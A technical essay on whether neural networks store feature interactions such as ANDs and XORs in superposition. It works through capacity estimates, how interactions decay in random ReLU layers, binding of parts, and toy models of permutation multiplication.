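The difference between k² and k concerns how easily the information can be read. An activation vector can determine which features are active even when no single linear readout recovers each of them reliably. Recovering them then means solving an optimization problem, which a single layer of neurons cannot do. Several layers might approximate the solution, and Vompa proposes a method that recovers features through learned iterative refinement. But if a later part of the network could decode activations that well, it could recover the basic features and work out any interaction from them. The case for storing interactions therefore depends on later layers reading them linearly.

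### How many interactions are active at once

These widths all grow only logarithmically with M, the number of stored features, so whether interactions fit depends mainly on k, the number active at once. Suppose there are N = 1,000 basic features and s = 10 of them are true on a given input. A pairwise AND is true if both its features are among the ten, so C(10,2) = 45 ANDs are true. A pairwise XOR is true if exactly one of its features is among the ten, so 10 × 990 = 9,900 XORs are true. There are 499,500 features of each kind, but 220 times as many XORs as ANDs are active.

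The table gives the width from the formula above for several families. Each row includes the basic features.

| Stored family | Stored features M | Active features k | Width for 99% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic features alone | 1,000 | 10 | 920 |
| ANDs up to order two | 500,500 | 55 | 7,800 |
| ANDs up to order three | about 1.7 × 10^8 | 175 | 33,000 |
| ANDs of every order up to ten | about 2.7 × 10^23 | 1,023 | 480,000 |
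| XORs up to order two | 500,500 | 9,910 | no saving |
| XORs up to order three | about 1.7 × 10^8 | about 4.9 million | no saving |
| XORs of every order | about 10^301 | about 5 × 10^300 | no saving |

"No saving" means that the formula gives a width greater than M, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer dimensions. For XORs up to order two, the formula gives 1.4 million dimensions for 500,500 features. The ANDs stop at order ten because only ten features are true at once here, so an AND of more than ten is never true. Each non-empty group of the ten true features gives one true AND, for a total of 2^10 − 1 = 1,023. Each additional true feature roughly doubles k, so representing ANDs of every order takes many more dimensions as s grows.

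The formula gives a larger width than necessary, and a better cut-off reduces it. There are far more inactive features than active ones, so the largest error is usually among the inactive features, and the best cut-off is above 1/2. The largest of n normally distributed errors is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. *The Ball and the Box* applies this estimate separately to the k active features and the M − k inactive ones. If the two largest errors have to add up to less than 1, the pairwise ANDs in the table need a width of only about 3,500. At LLaMA-2-13B's width, a cut-off at 0.6 misreads one of the 500,500 features on about one input in 200.

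But the margin disappears quickly as s grows. By the same estimate, a width of 5,120 is enough for pairwise ANDs with up to about 12 true features. With 20 true features, 210 stored features are active, and even the best cut-off makes about 50 mistakes per input. With 30, it misses about two thirds of the active features. Nobody knows the value of s for a real language model, and that value depends on which properties one counts as basic.

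Basic features and their pairwise ANDs can be stored in far fewer dimensions than the worst-case construction of Garg and colleagues requires. That construction covers every possible set of k active features, but ANDs can only be active in the patterns that the true basic features produce. For k = 55, it would need about 635,000 dimensions, more than one per feature, to keep errors below 1/2. There are about 2.7 × 10^23 inputs with at most ten true basic features, and applying the union bound to all of them shows that about 29,500 dimensions are enough to read every basic feature and pairwise AND without error on every such input. This result does not contradict their lower bound, which also concerns arbitrary sets of active features.

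### Reading XORs from stored ANDs

Suppose a network of width 5,120 gave every pairwise XOR its own random direction. If we read each XOR along its direction, the interference would have a standard deviation of 1.39, larger than the signal of 1, and a cut-off at 1/2 would be wrong about 36% of the time.

A better-chosen probe can do much more, because the 9,900 active XORs are far from independent. Each XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so the directions of the active XORs add up to ten large vectors, one for each true feature, minus twice the directions assigned to the 45 pairs in which both features are true. There are only 1,000 possible large vectors, so in 5,120 dimensions a probe can be perpendicular to all of them. It then reads the AND of its two features, with interference only from the 45 pairs.

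The network can get the same result more simply by storing the basic features and the ANDs. A probe for a XOR b adds the directions of a and b and subtracts twice the direction of their AND. This readout direction has squared length 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so interference is √6 times as large as for a single stored feature. At a width of 5,120 with ten true features, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and a cut-off at 1/2 gives the wrong value for an XOR about 2.5% of the time. XORs in a network six times as wide would be as reliable as ANDs in this one.

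So highly accurate probes for many pairwise XORs don't imply that the network has a direction for each XOR, because we would expect the same result if it stored ANDs. The method gets worse for larger groups because the readout gets longer and more ANDs are active. The squared length of the readout for an XOR of r features is (5^r − 1)/4, which is 31 for three features and 156 for four.

### Learned directions and random ones

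The estimates above assume random directions, but the directions in trained networks are somewhat worse for linear reading. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared both with a lower limit on interference. If each linear readout gives 1 for its own feature, the squared responses to other features, averaged over all pairs, must be at least (M − d)/(d(M − 1)). Random directions came within 0.05% of this limit in all seven of their tests.

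They then examined 40 published matrices of directions. Sixteen were weight matrices from a model, and 24 came from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. With the best linear readouts, all 40 had more interference than random directions, from 0.55% to 20% above the limit. For any set of directions, there is a point where so many features are active that some feature is no longer linearly readable on every input. The 40 matrices were guaranteed to reach that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same shape. This result concerns the worst feature on the worst input, so it doesn't mean typical readings fail.

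Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of a model came within 0.65% of the limit. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess interference comes from what the model learned, not from the method of finding directions. A plausible explanation is that trained networks give related features similar directions. This would matter for interactions because a feature such as "positive and about football" is related to both of its parts. If so, a width that is barely enough for random directions would be too small for a trained network.

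### Dense features and high-order XORs

If each of the 1,000 basic features is true on half of all inputs, independently of the others, then about 500 basic features, 250,000 pairwise XORs (half of the total) and 125,000 pairwise ANDs are active at a time. At a width of 5,120, interference from the ANDs and basic features alone has a standard deviation of about 4.9. Better linear readouts can't solve this problem. By the variance bound from the counting argument, the shares of variance they explain, summed over the 500,500 basic features and pairwise XORs, cannot exceed the width d, so the average share is at most about 1%.

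For XORs of every order, sparse basic features don't help either. If a feature A is true on some input, adding A to a group of features or removing it switches the group's XOR between true and false. All the groups can therefore be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they contain A, and exactly one of the two has a true XOR. So exactly half of all XORs are true, whether one basic feature is true or 500 are.

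Superposition is therefore a realistic way for a network as wide as a language model to store all the pairwise ANDs of sparse features, provided that only about a dozen basic features are true at once. It also works for any chosen set of interactions, of any order, if few of them are true at once. "First name Michael and last name Jordan" is a good candidate because it is useful and almost always false. Pairwise XORs can also be read indirectly, through the ANDs. Superposition cannot store all the pairwise interactions of dense features, nor can it store the XORs of every order that the exponential count depends on.

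These estimates cover only storage and reading. Hänni and colleagues show that a layer of neurons can also compute pairwise ANDs from inputs that are themselves in superposition, with a bounded error in each value. But even where a network has room to store the combinations, it could keep only the basic features and compute a combination when a later layer needs it.

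## The view that interactions are by-products that weaken with order

Marks's first reply to his own counting argument was that XORs might be readable by accident. On the view that grew out of this reply, most interactions appear because the network computes its basic features imperfectly, and they weaken as they combine more features. The network has no dedicated computation or directions for them. Rohin Shah and a reader who posts as Hoagy set out this view in comments on Marks's post, and existing mathematics makes parts of it exact.

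### Features that share neurons and attention heads

Hoagy suggested that a model doesn't compute a XOR b at all. Instead, it computes a slightly differently when b is true. Suppose that a on its own adds a vector p to the activations and b on its own adds q, but that the two together add p + q + e. The activation vector is then

ap + bq + (ab)e.

If e lies outside the plane of p and q, a probe can be perpendicular to both p and q and still respond to e. The probe then reads the product ab, and a + b − 2ab gives the XOR of a and b. Without noise, this works no matter how short e is.

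Attention heads could produce such a vector. A head copies information between positions in a text, and its attention weights over those positions add up to 1, so a head that copies more of b has less weight left for a. Suppose a head outputs p when only a is true, q when only b is true and nothing when neither is. When both are true, it splits its attention equally and outputs (p + q)/2. A probe cannot read the XOR from this head alone, because (p + q)/2 lies exactly midway between the two outputs for which the XOR is true. But other heads may write the same features along directions p′ and q′ without either feature reducing the weight on the other. The total is then a(p + p′) + b(q + q′) − ab(p + q)/2, and a probe can isolate ab unless the three vectors lie in one plane.

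A ReLU neuron that gives nonzero weight to both a and b also produces an interaction between them in its output, unless its input stays on the same side of zero for all four combinations of a and b. Hoagy expected these by-products to persist in networks because allowing them lets a network fit more computation into the same number of layers.

He predicted from this idea that XOR probes should beat chance even in small models, and that the activations should lie close to the probe's boundary. He also predicted that probes should find XORs in a hand-built network that computes features in superposition but was not designed to compute XORs. Beating chance is weak evidence for the idea, because a line can classify three of the four combinations correctly without any interaction.

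### The decay postulate

Shah grouped mechanisms like this one as incidental explanations and added a "decay postulate", which holds that an accidental XOR becomes weaker as it combines more basic features. A network with N basic features might then carry about N²/2 pairwise XORs and few XORs of more than two features, instead of 2^N XORs. The postulate would also explain why basic features seem to be more salient than XORs, meaning that activations vary more along the directions of basic features.

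This difference in salience affects how well probes generalize. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for a on texts where b is always false. On those texts a and a XOR b are the same, so the probe may put weight on both directions. If activations are twice as large along a's direction as along the XOR's, and the probe's weights have the same 2:1 ratio, the two directions contribute 4 and 1 to the score when a is true, for a total of 5. When b becomes true, the XOR's contribution changes sign and the score falls to 3, which is closer to 0 but still has the correct sign. If the two directions were equally salient, the score would fall to 0.

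Marks asked how a network could compute XORs of basic features without also computing XORs of XORs, since the two operations look alike. Shah replied that the network doesn't need to track which features are basic. In a simple model, every layer turns two features of amplitude A and B into an interaction of amplitude ηAB, where η is a small number. Basic features have amplitude 1, so a pairwise interaction has amplitude η. When a later layer combines this interaction with a third basic feature, the result has amplitude η². An interaction of r features has amplitude η^(r−1), even though the network applies the same rule at every step. With η = 0.1, a three-way interaction has a hundredth of the amplitude of a basic feature.

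### Parity functions and sign flips

That model assumes a small η. To derive the decay for a particular kind of network, we need to separate a neuron's output into interactions of each order, which we can do with parity functions.

Write every basic feature as +1 when true and −1 when false. The AND of two features u and v is then

(1 + u)/2 × (1 + v)/2 = (1 + u + v + uv)/4,

which is 1 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise. The opposite coding, with −1 for true, gives the version in the first section, where u and v have minus signs. Switching between the codings only changes the signs of parity functions of odd order. An AND of r features is a product of r factors like these, so it equals the average of all 2^r parity functions of its features. For an AND of ten features, pairs therefore add only about 4% of the variance to the 1% that single features explain when all inputs are equally likely.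 If high-order parities fade, most of this AND fades with them.

A sign flip swaps true and false for every feature in a chosen set T. There are 2^N sign flips, including the one that changes nothing, and doing two in a row gives another sign flip, so they form a group. A flip multiplies the parity function of a set S by −1 once for every feature that S and T share, so it never turns one parity function into another. Functions that behave this way are called characters, or one-dimensional representations, of the group. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* state the property as χ_S(x + y) = χ_S(x)χ_S(y), where χ_S is the parity function of S and x + y is the feature-by-feature XOR of two inputs.

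The same products show why parity functions are uncorrelated when all inputs are equally likely. The product of two different parity functions is the parity of the features that belong to exactly one of the two sets, because shared features appear squared and u² = 1. Flipping any one of these features changes the product's sign, so the product is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and averages 0. The 2^N parity functions therefore form an orthonormal basis for functions of N binary features, a standard result (O'Donnell, 2014).

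Other bases exist, such as the 2^N ANDs. *A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (2008) recommends the parity functions because each has a simple computational meaning. For random networks they have the further advantage of fitting the symmetry:

1. Consider a linear operation on functions that gives the same result whether we flip features before or after applying it. When we apply it to a parity function, the result must change sign under exactly the same flips as that parity function does. No other parity function does this, so the operation can only multiply the parity function by a number.
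2. Suppose that relabeling the features makes no difference either. Some relabeling turns any set of r features into any other set of r, so all parity functions of order r have the same multiplier.

An operation with both symmetries is therefore described by N + 1 numbers, one for each order from 0 to N, instead of 2^N.

### Decay from noisy readings

Noise is one such operation. Suppose a later part of the network receives a reading of +1 or −1 for each feature, with independent errors, and each reading has correlation ρ with the true value. A correlation of 0.9 means the reading is right 95% of the time. The product of r readings has correlation ρ^r with the true parity, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

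With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.81 for two features, 0.73 for three and 0.35 for ten. The product of the readings then gives the correct parity about 90%, 86% and 67% of the time. If the features are independent and equally often true and false, no later computation on the same readings can do better.

This decay is too slow to explain Shah's view by itself. At ρ = 0.9 the correlation halves only every six or seven features, so a network that represented all the pairwise XORs would represent the three-way XORs nearly as well. Networks may also correct errors as they go, as some layers designed by Hänni and colleagues do. If two features are always misread together, the errors cancel in their product, so the pairwise parity has no error.

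### Decay in a random layer

Random weights produce a much steeper decay. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) analyzes very wide networks whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Flipping a feature in such a network has the same effect as changing the sign of its weights, and the new weights are just as likely as the old ones. Relabeling the features makes no difference either, so averages over the neurons have both symmetries.

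Yang and Salman study the kernel of the network, which is the average over neurons of the product of a neuron's outputs on two inputs. It depends only on c, the average over features of the product of their values in the two inputs, so c is 1 if the inputs agree everywhere and −1 if they disagree everywhere. They prove that every parity function is an eigenfunction of the kernel, meaning that the kernel only multiplies it by a number, its eigenvalue. For parity functions other than the constant one, this number is also the average variance of a neuron's output along that parity. If the kernel is Φ(c), then for a fixed order r and a large N the eigenvalue is about

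Φ^(r)(0) / N^r,

where Φ^(r)(0) is the r-th derivative of Φ at zero. The power of N arises because each feature supplies only about 1/√N of the neuron's input, and an interaction of order r multiplies r such contributions. Its amplitude is therefore of order N^(−r/2), and its variance of order N^(−r).

For a layer of ReLU neurons without a bias (the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum), scaled so that the input of each neuron has variance 1, the kernel is

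Φ(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / 2π = [1 + πc/2 + c²/2 + c⁴/24 + …] / 2π.

The first derivative at zero is 1/4 and the second is 1/(2π), so a single feature has variance 1/(4N) and a pairwise parity has variance 1/(2πN²). The ratio of the parity's variance to the feature's is 2/(πN). With 1,000 features, a pairwise parity has about 1/1,571 of the variance of a single feature and 1/40 of its amplitude.

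The series has no term in c³, c⁵ or any higher odd power because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The input z is a weighted sum of single features, so z/2 contributes only order 1. Flipping the sign of every feature turns z into −z, which leaves |z| unchanged but reverses the sign of every parity of odd order. Therefore |z|/2 can contain only even orders.

The XOR of three features is not even threshold-readable from a layer of these neurons, however many it has. Any score computed as a weighted sum of the neurons, including the cut-off, is a weighted sum of single features plus a part that stays the same when we flip every feature. That flip reverses the XOR of three features. If the score classified every input and its opposite correctly, subtracting one score from the other would cancel the unchanging part, and the weighted sum of single features would classify the XOR correctly by itself, which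 no such sum can do.

Adding a bias removes this obstacle. Adding a second layer does too, because the constant part of the first layer's outputs acts as a bias for the second. The table gives the results of Yang and Salman's formulas for three random ReLU networks with many features. It omits the constant part of each neuron's output. In the second network, the random bias has the same variance as the weighted sum.

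| | One layer, no bias | One layer, random bias | Two layers, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in single features | 73% | 85% | 60% |
| Variance in all pairs | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Variance in all triples | 0 | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Variance in orders four and above | 3.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| One pair relative to one single feature | 0.64/N | 0.28/N | 0.92/N |
| One triple relative to one single feature | 0 | 0.09/N² | 0.58/N² |

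The last two rows fit the decay postulate closely. With 1,000 features, a triple in the two-layer network has less than a millionth of the variance of a single feature. But there are about N^r/r! parities of order r, which cancels the factor of N^(−r). All the pairs together have between a seventh and a half of the variance of the single features. Interactions as a whole therefore remain a substantial part of the activity, even though each one weakens quickly with order.

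Interactions also have to share the same dimensions. With 1,000 dense features and a width of 5,120, the variance bound limits linear readouts to about 1% of the variance of the average pairwise XOR. In a random layer, every pair has the same expected share, so a probe for any given pairwise XOR would barely beat guessing. The feature count includes only features that vary across the inputs, because a feature that never changes acts as part of the bias. Ten varying features form only 45 pairs, and at this width the bound doesn't rule out reading all of their XORs.

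Some random networks don't show this decay. Yang and Salman prove that in a wide, fully connected random network, the variance of a single parity never increases from one even order to the next, or from one odd order to the next, but it can stay constant. They compute the eigenvalues for a network with seven features, 32 layers, large weights, no bias and an S-shaped activation function called erf. In this network, all parities of odd order have equal variance and those of even order have none. The XOR of all seven features is therefore as strong as any single feature, while pairwise XORs are absent. Depth has a milder effect in ReLU networks. The share of variance in a given order rises with depth and then falls, and it peaks at a greater depth for higher orders.

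### Random layers on sparse inputs

These results assume that every feature is true half the time. Hänni and colleagues get a more favourable result for pairs of sparse features with values of 0 and 1. They prove that a single layer of ReLU neurons with normally distributed weights and no bias almost certainly makes the AND of every pair value-readable, with an error of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires that at most s features are true on any input, where s is fixed, but the total number of features N can be any fixed power of d.

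To read a AND b, they give each neuron a weight of +1 if its weights for a and b have the same sign and −1 if the signs differ, then rescale the weighted sum.

1. If a is false, a neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for a. The sign of that weight is positive as often as negative, so the contributions of different neurons cancel on average. The same holds if b is false.
2. If both are true, weights of the same sign push a neuron's input further up or further down than weights of opposite signs, which partly cancel. The ReLU passes the large positive inputs and cuts off the negative ones, so the neurons with matching signs have a higher average output. The total is then positive.
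3. The random part of the total shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of neurons grows.

The theorem doesn't give constants, but we can calculate them for a variant that Hänni and colleagues mention, in which a neuron's weight in the readout is the product of its weights for a and b. Suppose exactly s features are true and the weights have variance 1, so a neuron's input has variance s. If a and b are among the true features, the average contribution of a neuron is 1/√(2πs). If neither is, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is √(s/2). After rescaling so that a true AND reads 1 on average, the error over d neurons has a standard deviation of

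s√(π/d).

The number of features does not appear in this formula. For 5,120 neurons, the error is 0.12 when five features are true, 0.25 when ten are and 0.50 when twenty are. With a cut-off at 1/2, the readout misreads a given false AND about once in 40,000 inputs with five true features, 2% of the time with ten and 16% with twenty. a and b can also be read from the layer, with much smaller errors, so a + b − 2ab gives the XOR with about twice the error of the AND. An XOR probe built this way would be wrong about 2.5% of the time with five true features and 16% with ten.

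This accuracy is enough to read one chosen pair but not all pairs at once. If ten of 1,000 features are true, 45 pairwise ANDs are true, but a 2% error rate would produce about 11,000 false positives. Even with the best cut-off, 5,120 random neurons can classify every pair correctly on a typical input only when at most about five features are true. A network of the same width that gave every AND its own random direction could do so with up to about twelve true features.

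The sparsity condition has a second part because the signal, 1/√(2πs), depends on how many features are true on the particular input. If only a and b are true, their AND reads √(10/2) ≈ 2.2 times as high as when ten features are true. A cut-off can handle this variation, but the reading no longer equals the feature's value. In their appendix, Hänni and colleagues therefore require the activation vectors to have nearly the same length on all inputs, or add two layers that equalize the lengths. If the input features are themselves in superposition, their directions must also overlap very little. For growing s, the appendix gives the finite-width error as √(s/d), up to logarithms. In its proof, however, the noise has size √(s/d) and the signal has size 1/√s, so the noise-to-signal ratio is s/√d, which agrees with the formula above.

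The same calculation shows how quickly ANDs become harder to read as they include more features. Reading an AND of r features from the products of r weights gives an error proportional to s^(r/2)/√d, so each further feature multiplies the required number of neurons by about s. With ten true features out of 1,000, that factor is 10, compared with N, or 1,000, for dense features. Three-way ANDs again need a bias, since without one the signal in this readout is zero. If every neuron has a bias of minus one standard deviation of its input, a readout from 5,120 neurons has an error of 0.16 for a pairwise AND and 0.50 for a three-way AND. With a cut-off of 1/2, the pairwise AND is misread about once in 1,200 times and the three-way AND once in six. Shah's guess that accidental interactions mostly stop after pairs is about right for a layer like this one.

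No training has shaped these interactions, and nothing in the network uses them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain Marks's XORs. They add that finding a probe direction that explains even 80% of a feature's variance may not be strong evidence that a model uses the feature.

### Trained weights

The symmetry that makes these results exact holds before training. Training gives some features larger weights than others and makes certain features share neurons, so two parities of the same order no longer have to be equally strong. Hoagy's mechanism requires only that features share parts of the network, so it could survive training. But the rate of decay could then differ between groups of features, and the mathematics does not determine that rate. Experiments that shuffle a trained model's weights give evidence about how much of the effect depends on what the model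 has learned, and others test whether redundant, noisy features could reveal XORs by accident.

A trained network can also amplify a particular parity. If S = a + b + c, the XOR of the three features is

S − 2ReLU(S − 1) + 2ReLU(S − 2).

Two neurons are therefore enough to make a three-way XOR as salient as a basic feature if training produces these weights. However, parities of many features are hard to learn.

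Marks objected that some XORs behave like basic features, which an incidental explanation would struggle to account for. Shah agreed that such XORs exist and thought they arise because they are useful. He expected incidental effects to account for the XORs that have no use. This division is reasonable, but it makes the view hard to refute, because anyone who finds a strong XOR can suppose that the model needs it. Marks's example of a useless XOR was "the statement is true" XOR "the text mentions a banana". Shah suspected that this one was incidental, but noted that an XOR with "the text contains *not*" could help a model handle negation. A strong XOR of three or more features that nobody can find a use for would be better evidence against the view than any pairwise example.

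The postulate's predictions also depend on which features count as basic. In a random layer, the basic features are those that reach it as strong, separate inputs, and the decay starts from them. Someone who took colour and turn as basic in the Othello network would expect ownership, which combines them, to be faint. But if ownership and turn are the features that arrive with large amplitudes, the postulate predicts that colour is the faint by-product.

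## The view that networks store parts and combine them when needed

A third answer to the counting argument is that a network can store the parts instead of their combinations, and combine them only where a later layer uses the result. Suppose a network tracks objects with five attributes, such as colour, shape and size, and each attribute has ten possible values. There are then 10^5 = 100,000 possible objects. If each of the 50 values has its own direction, the activation vector of an object is the sum of five directions, and every object gets a different vector.

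An object has only one value of each attribute, so the ten directions for an attribute's values can point to the corners of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), which takes nine dimensions. All five attributes fit in 45 dimensions without interference. A weighted sum of these 45 numbers plus a constant can give the exact value of any function of one attribute. Each of the 100,000 objects is also threshold-readable, because an object is the AND of its five values. A later layer can compute an exact 1 or 0 for an object with one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₅ − 4), where the x's are the readings of its five values.

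Parts are also easier to learn than combinations. A million random examples include each object about ten times, but each value about 100,000 times. Since "red" adds the same vector to the representation of every red object, a probe fitted on some red objects also works on the others.

Storing only parts also means that fewer features are active at once, so a network needs much less width to hold the parts in superposition than to hold their combinations as well.

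### Composition and superposition

Researchers often describe both kinds of storage as "distributed representation". Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates them. In composition, several features are active together and jointly describe the input. In superposition, features share neurons or directions. He illustrates the difference with coloured shapes, an example he takes from Thorpe (1989). With four colours and four shapes there are 16 objects, and a network could encode them in at least three ways:

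- A local code has one neuron for each object.
- A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape.
- A dense code gives each object its own pattern over four neurons, just as four binary digits can number 16 things.

The codes differ in which sets of objects a weighted sum with a cut-off can select. The 16 objects form 2^16 = 65,536 possible sets, and we can count how many are selectable under each code. The last row assumes that the dense code assigns its patterns at random.

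| | Local | Compositional | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Selectable sets of objects | 65,536 | 6,902 | 1,882 |
| Chance that a given colour is selectable | 100% | 100% | 5% |

With two colours and two shapes, the compositional count is 14 out of 16, the same as for the square in the first section. The set "black circles and white triangles, but not black triangles or white circles" is an XOR of colour and shape, and only the local code is sure to make it selectable.

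The local code is the most flexible but generalizes worst. If the data used to fit a probe for "red" contain no red triangles, they don't determine what weight the probe should give the red-triangle neuron. The compositional code has a neuron for red, so the probe extends to red triangles. In a dense code with random patterns, the pattern for a new object has no relation to its colour. Olah notes that a probe for "red" would succeed on the local code, although he doesn't think that code should count as having a "red" feature.

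Composition and superposition compete for a limited number of distinguishable states. A set of m binary neurons has 2^m states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n states, so n can't exceed m. If only one item is present at a time, the same neurons can encode 2^m items, but recovering them generally takes a nonlinear decoder.

Sparse features lie between these extremes. If exactly ten of 1,000 features are true, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible combinations, and 78 bits are enough to give each one a different label. Unrestricted combinations would need 1,000 bits. Olah describes the combinations that rarely occur as holes in which a network can store further features. One of Thorpe's codes for the coloured shapes uses such holes. Two neurons together stand for green and two others for square, and colours share neurons only with other colours, as shapes do with other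 shapes. This limits confusion because each object has only one colour and one shape.

A network can distinguish many combinations without features. A single activation between 0 and 1 with 20 binary digits can distinguish about a million inputs. Checking whether this number is at least 1/2 gives only its first digit, but a ReLU network can extract the rest by finding the first digit, subtracting its value, doubling the remainder and repeating. Theorists use constructions like this to prove how much small networks can memorize.

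Training probably doesn't find such solutions. To separate neighbouring values, the network needs weights of about a million, and with more digits it soon runs out of numerical precision. But a network that has memorized a large amount of patternless data might hold something closer to a dense binary code than to a list of features. We would then have no good way to say which combinations of features it represents.

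### What a sum of parts loses

When a network represents an object as a sum of its parts, few functions of the whole object can be read out linearly. Weighted sums of the 45 numbers, plus a constant, form a 46-dimensional space, while all functions of the 100,000 objects form a 100,000-dimensional space. For a yes-or-no function whose answers are assigned to the objects at random, the best weighted sum explains about 0.045% of the variance on average. Later layers can still compute such a function, but they need neurons to do so.

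A more serious loss occurs when two objects are present at once. A red square and a blue circle give the sum

red + square + blue + circle,

which is also the sum for a red circle and a blue square. No later computation can tell these scenes apart, however many neurons it has. This is the binding problem. In the example with four colours and four shapes, there are 136 possible pairs of objects, including pairs of identical ones, but only 100 different sums. The problem gets worse with more attributes. For two objects that differ in all five attributes, 16 different scenes have the same sum, and for three such objects there are 1,296.

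The local code avoids this because every object has its own neuron. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can also avoid it by keeping a separate activation vector for each position in the text. In "a red square and a blue circle", the vector at "square" can hold one object and the vector at "circle" the other. Binding becomes a problem when one vector has to represent both objects.

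### Binding by multiplication

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed solving the problem by multiplying vectors instead of adding them. To bind a colour vector u to a shape vector v, the network forms their tensor product, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. It then adds the grids of all the objects in the scene. If the shape vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the summed grid for a red square and a blue circle by the vector for "square" removes the circle and leaves the vector for "red".

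Each vector added to the product multiplies the product's width by its own. A colour vector of width 4 and a shape vector of width 4 make a grid of 16 numbers, the same as the number of neurons in the local code. Binding five attributes with ten values each takes 100,000 numbers.

For binary features, the tensor product contains exactly the combinations in the counting argument. If we write feature a as the vector (1, a) and feature b as (1, b), their tensor product is (1, a, b, ab). The product over all N features has 2^N numbers, one for the AND of each group of features. If the features are written as +1 and −1, the same product gives the parity functions.

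A network can preserve the pairing of parts with far fewer numbers by binding every part to a label for its object. With two labels and 50 values, this takes 100 numbers. But not every interaction between parts can be read from a weighted sum of those numbers. For example, "there is a red square" is true if either object is both red and square, and no weighted sum separates the scenes where this is true from the rest.

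Vector-symbolic architectures compress the tensor product back to a fixed width. Tony Plate's version, developed in the 1990s, uses circular convolution to combine two vectors of width d into another vector of width d. Each number in the result is the sum of d entries from the d × d grid, taken along a diagonal that wraps around at the edges. The compression loses information, so extracting a part returns a noisy copy, which the system replaces with the closest vector in its list of known parts.

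A simpler version uses random vectors of +1s and −1s and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying by "square" a second time undoes the binding, because every coordinate of "square" times itself is 1. The other objects in the scene add noise of the same size as the interference between random directions. By the earlier formula, a width of about 260 is enough to tell which two of the 100,000 objects are present, with at most a 1% chance of any mistake. Every object has its own direction, but the network has to store only the 50 vectors from which it can generate all 100,000.

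A product is nearly perpendicular to each of its factors, so a probe for "red" fails on this code. A network that needs both the parts and the combinations has to store the parts as well.

### A rule in place of a table

Networks trained to combine permutations show how a rule can replace a large table of interactions. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two rearrangements in a row is equivalent to doing a single one. A network that takes two permutations in order and outputs the combined one has 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. It could treat each case as an AND of "the first permutation is this one" and "the second is that one".

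But each permutation of five objects can be described by its parts, 25 yes-or-no features of the form "the object in place i goes to place j". The combined permutation moves an object from i to j if, for some place l, the first permutation moves it from i to l and the second moves it from l to j. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 choices of i, l and j, so 125 ANDs of parts are enough for all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

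The 25 features vary in only 16 dimensions, because exactly one object goes to each place. These 16 dimensions correspond to the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix. Each permutation has such a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their combination. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation of the group of permutations. Single numbers were enough for the sign flips in the previous section, but permutations need matrices because their order matters, and multiplying single numbers gives the same result in either order.

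Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks with one hidden layer learn the following algorithm:

1. Look up the matrices for the two input permutations.
2. Multiply the matrices, which takes 64 products of pairs of numbers.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix of the answer's inverse and add up the diagonal entries. This total is 4 for the correct answer and at most 2 for any other.

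In the network studied most closely, the input vectors for the 120 permutations spanned only 17 dimensions. Sixteen were the matrix entries, and the other was the sign of the permutation, which is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

In the neurons associated with the 4 × 4 matrices, the two input matrices accounted for 77% of the variance and the matrix of the combined permutation for only 11%. Yet removing that 11% raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 that random guessing gives. Removing the input matrices from the neurons' outputs made no difference. The network's output therefore depended on the small part of the activity that represented the interaction between the inputs.

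Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found that neurons compared parts of the permutations, and they found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for multiplication of the signs. For example, one neuron might test whether the combined permutation moves an object from place 1 to place 5. It receives one of the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, depending on where the first permutation sends the object in place 1. It also receives the negative of one of these numbers, depending on which place's object the second permutation moves to place 5. The two inputs cancel exactly when the places match.

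A ReLU discards negative totals, so a network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps both positive and negative mismatches, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. They argue that the matrix account would not predict this.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts. Each permutation's 4 × 4 matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron that compares projections of these vectors responds to matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and takes only a few values, as Stander and colleagues found. A complete set of comparisons requires 25 neurons.

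Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy without running every input. They guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of their 100 networks, and they say they understand only about half of the networks. The comparison account of Stander and colleagues gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the comparison account could not describe and got similar results, so the interventions are weak evidence for that account.

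The dispute is about how ReLUs combine the parts. On all three accounts, the network uses the structure of permutations instead of storing 14,400 unrelated cases. It can also memorize cases, and usually does so first. In the 20 runs in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), every network had memorized its 5,760 training pairs by step 390, but the median network didn't reach 95% accuracy on the other 8,640 pairs until step 64,050. Researchers call such late generalization grokking.

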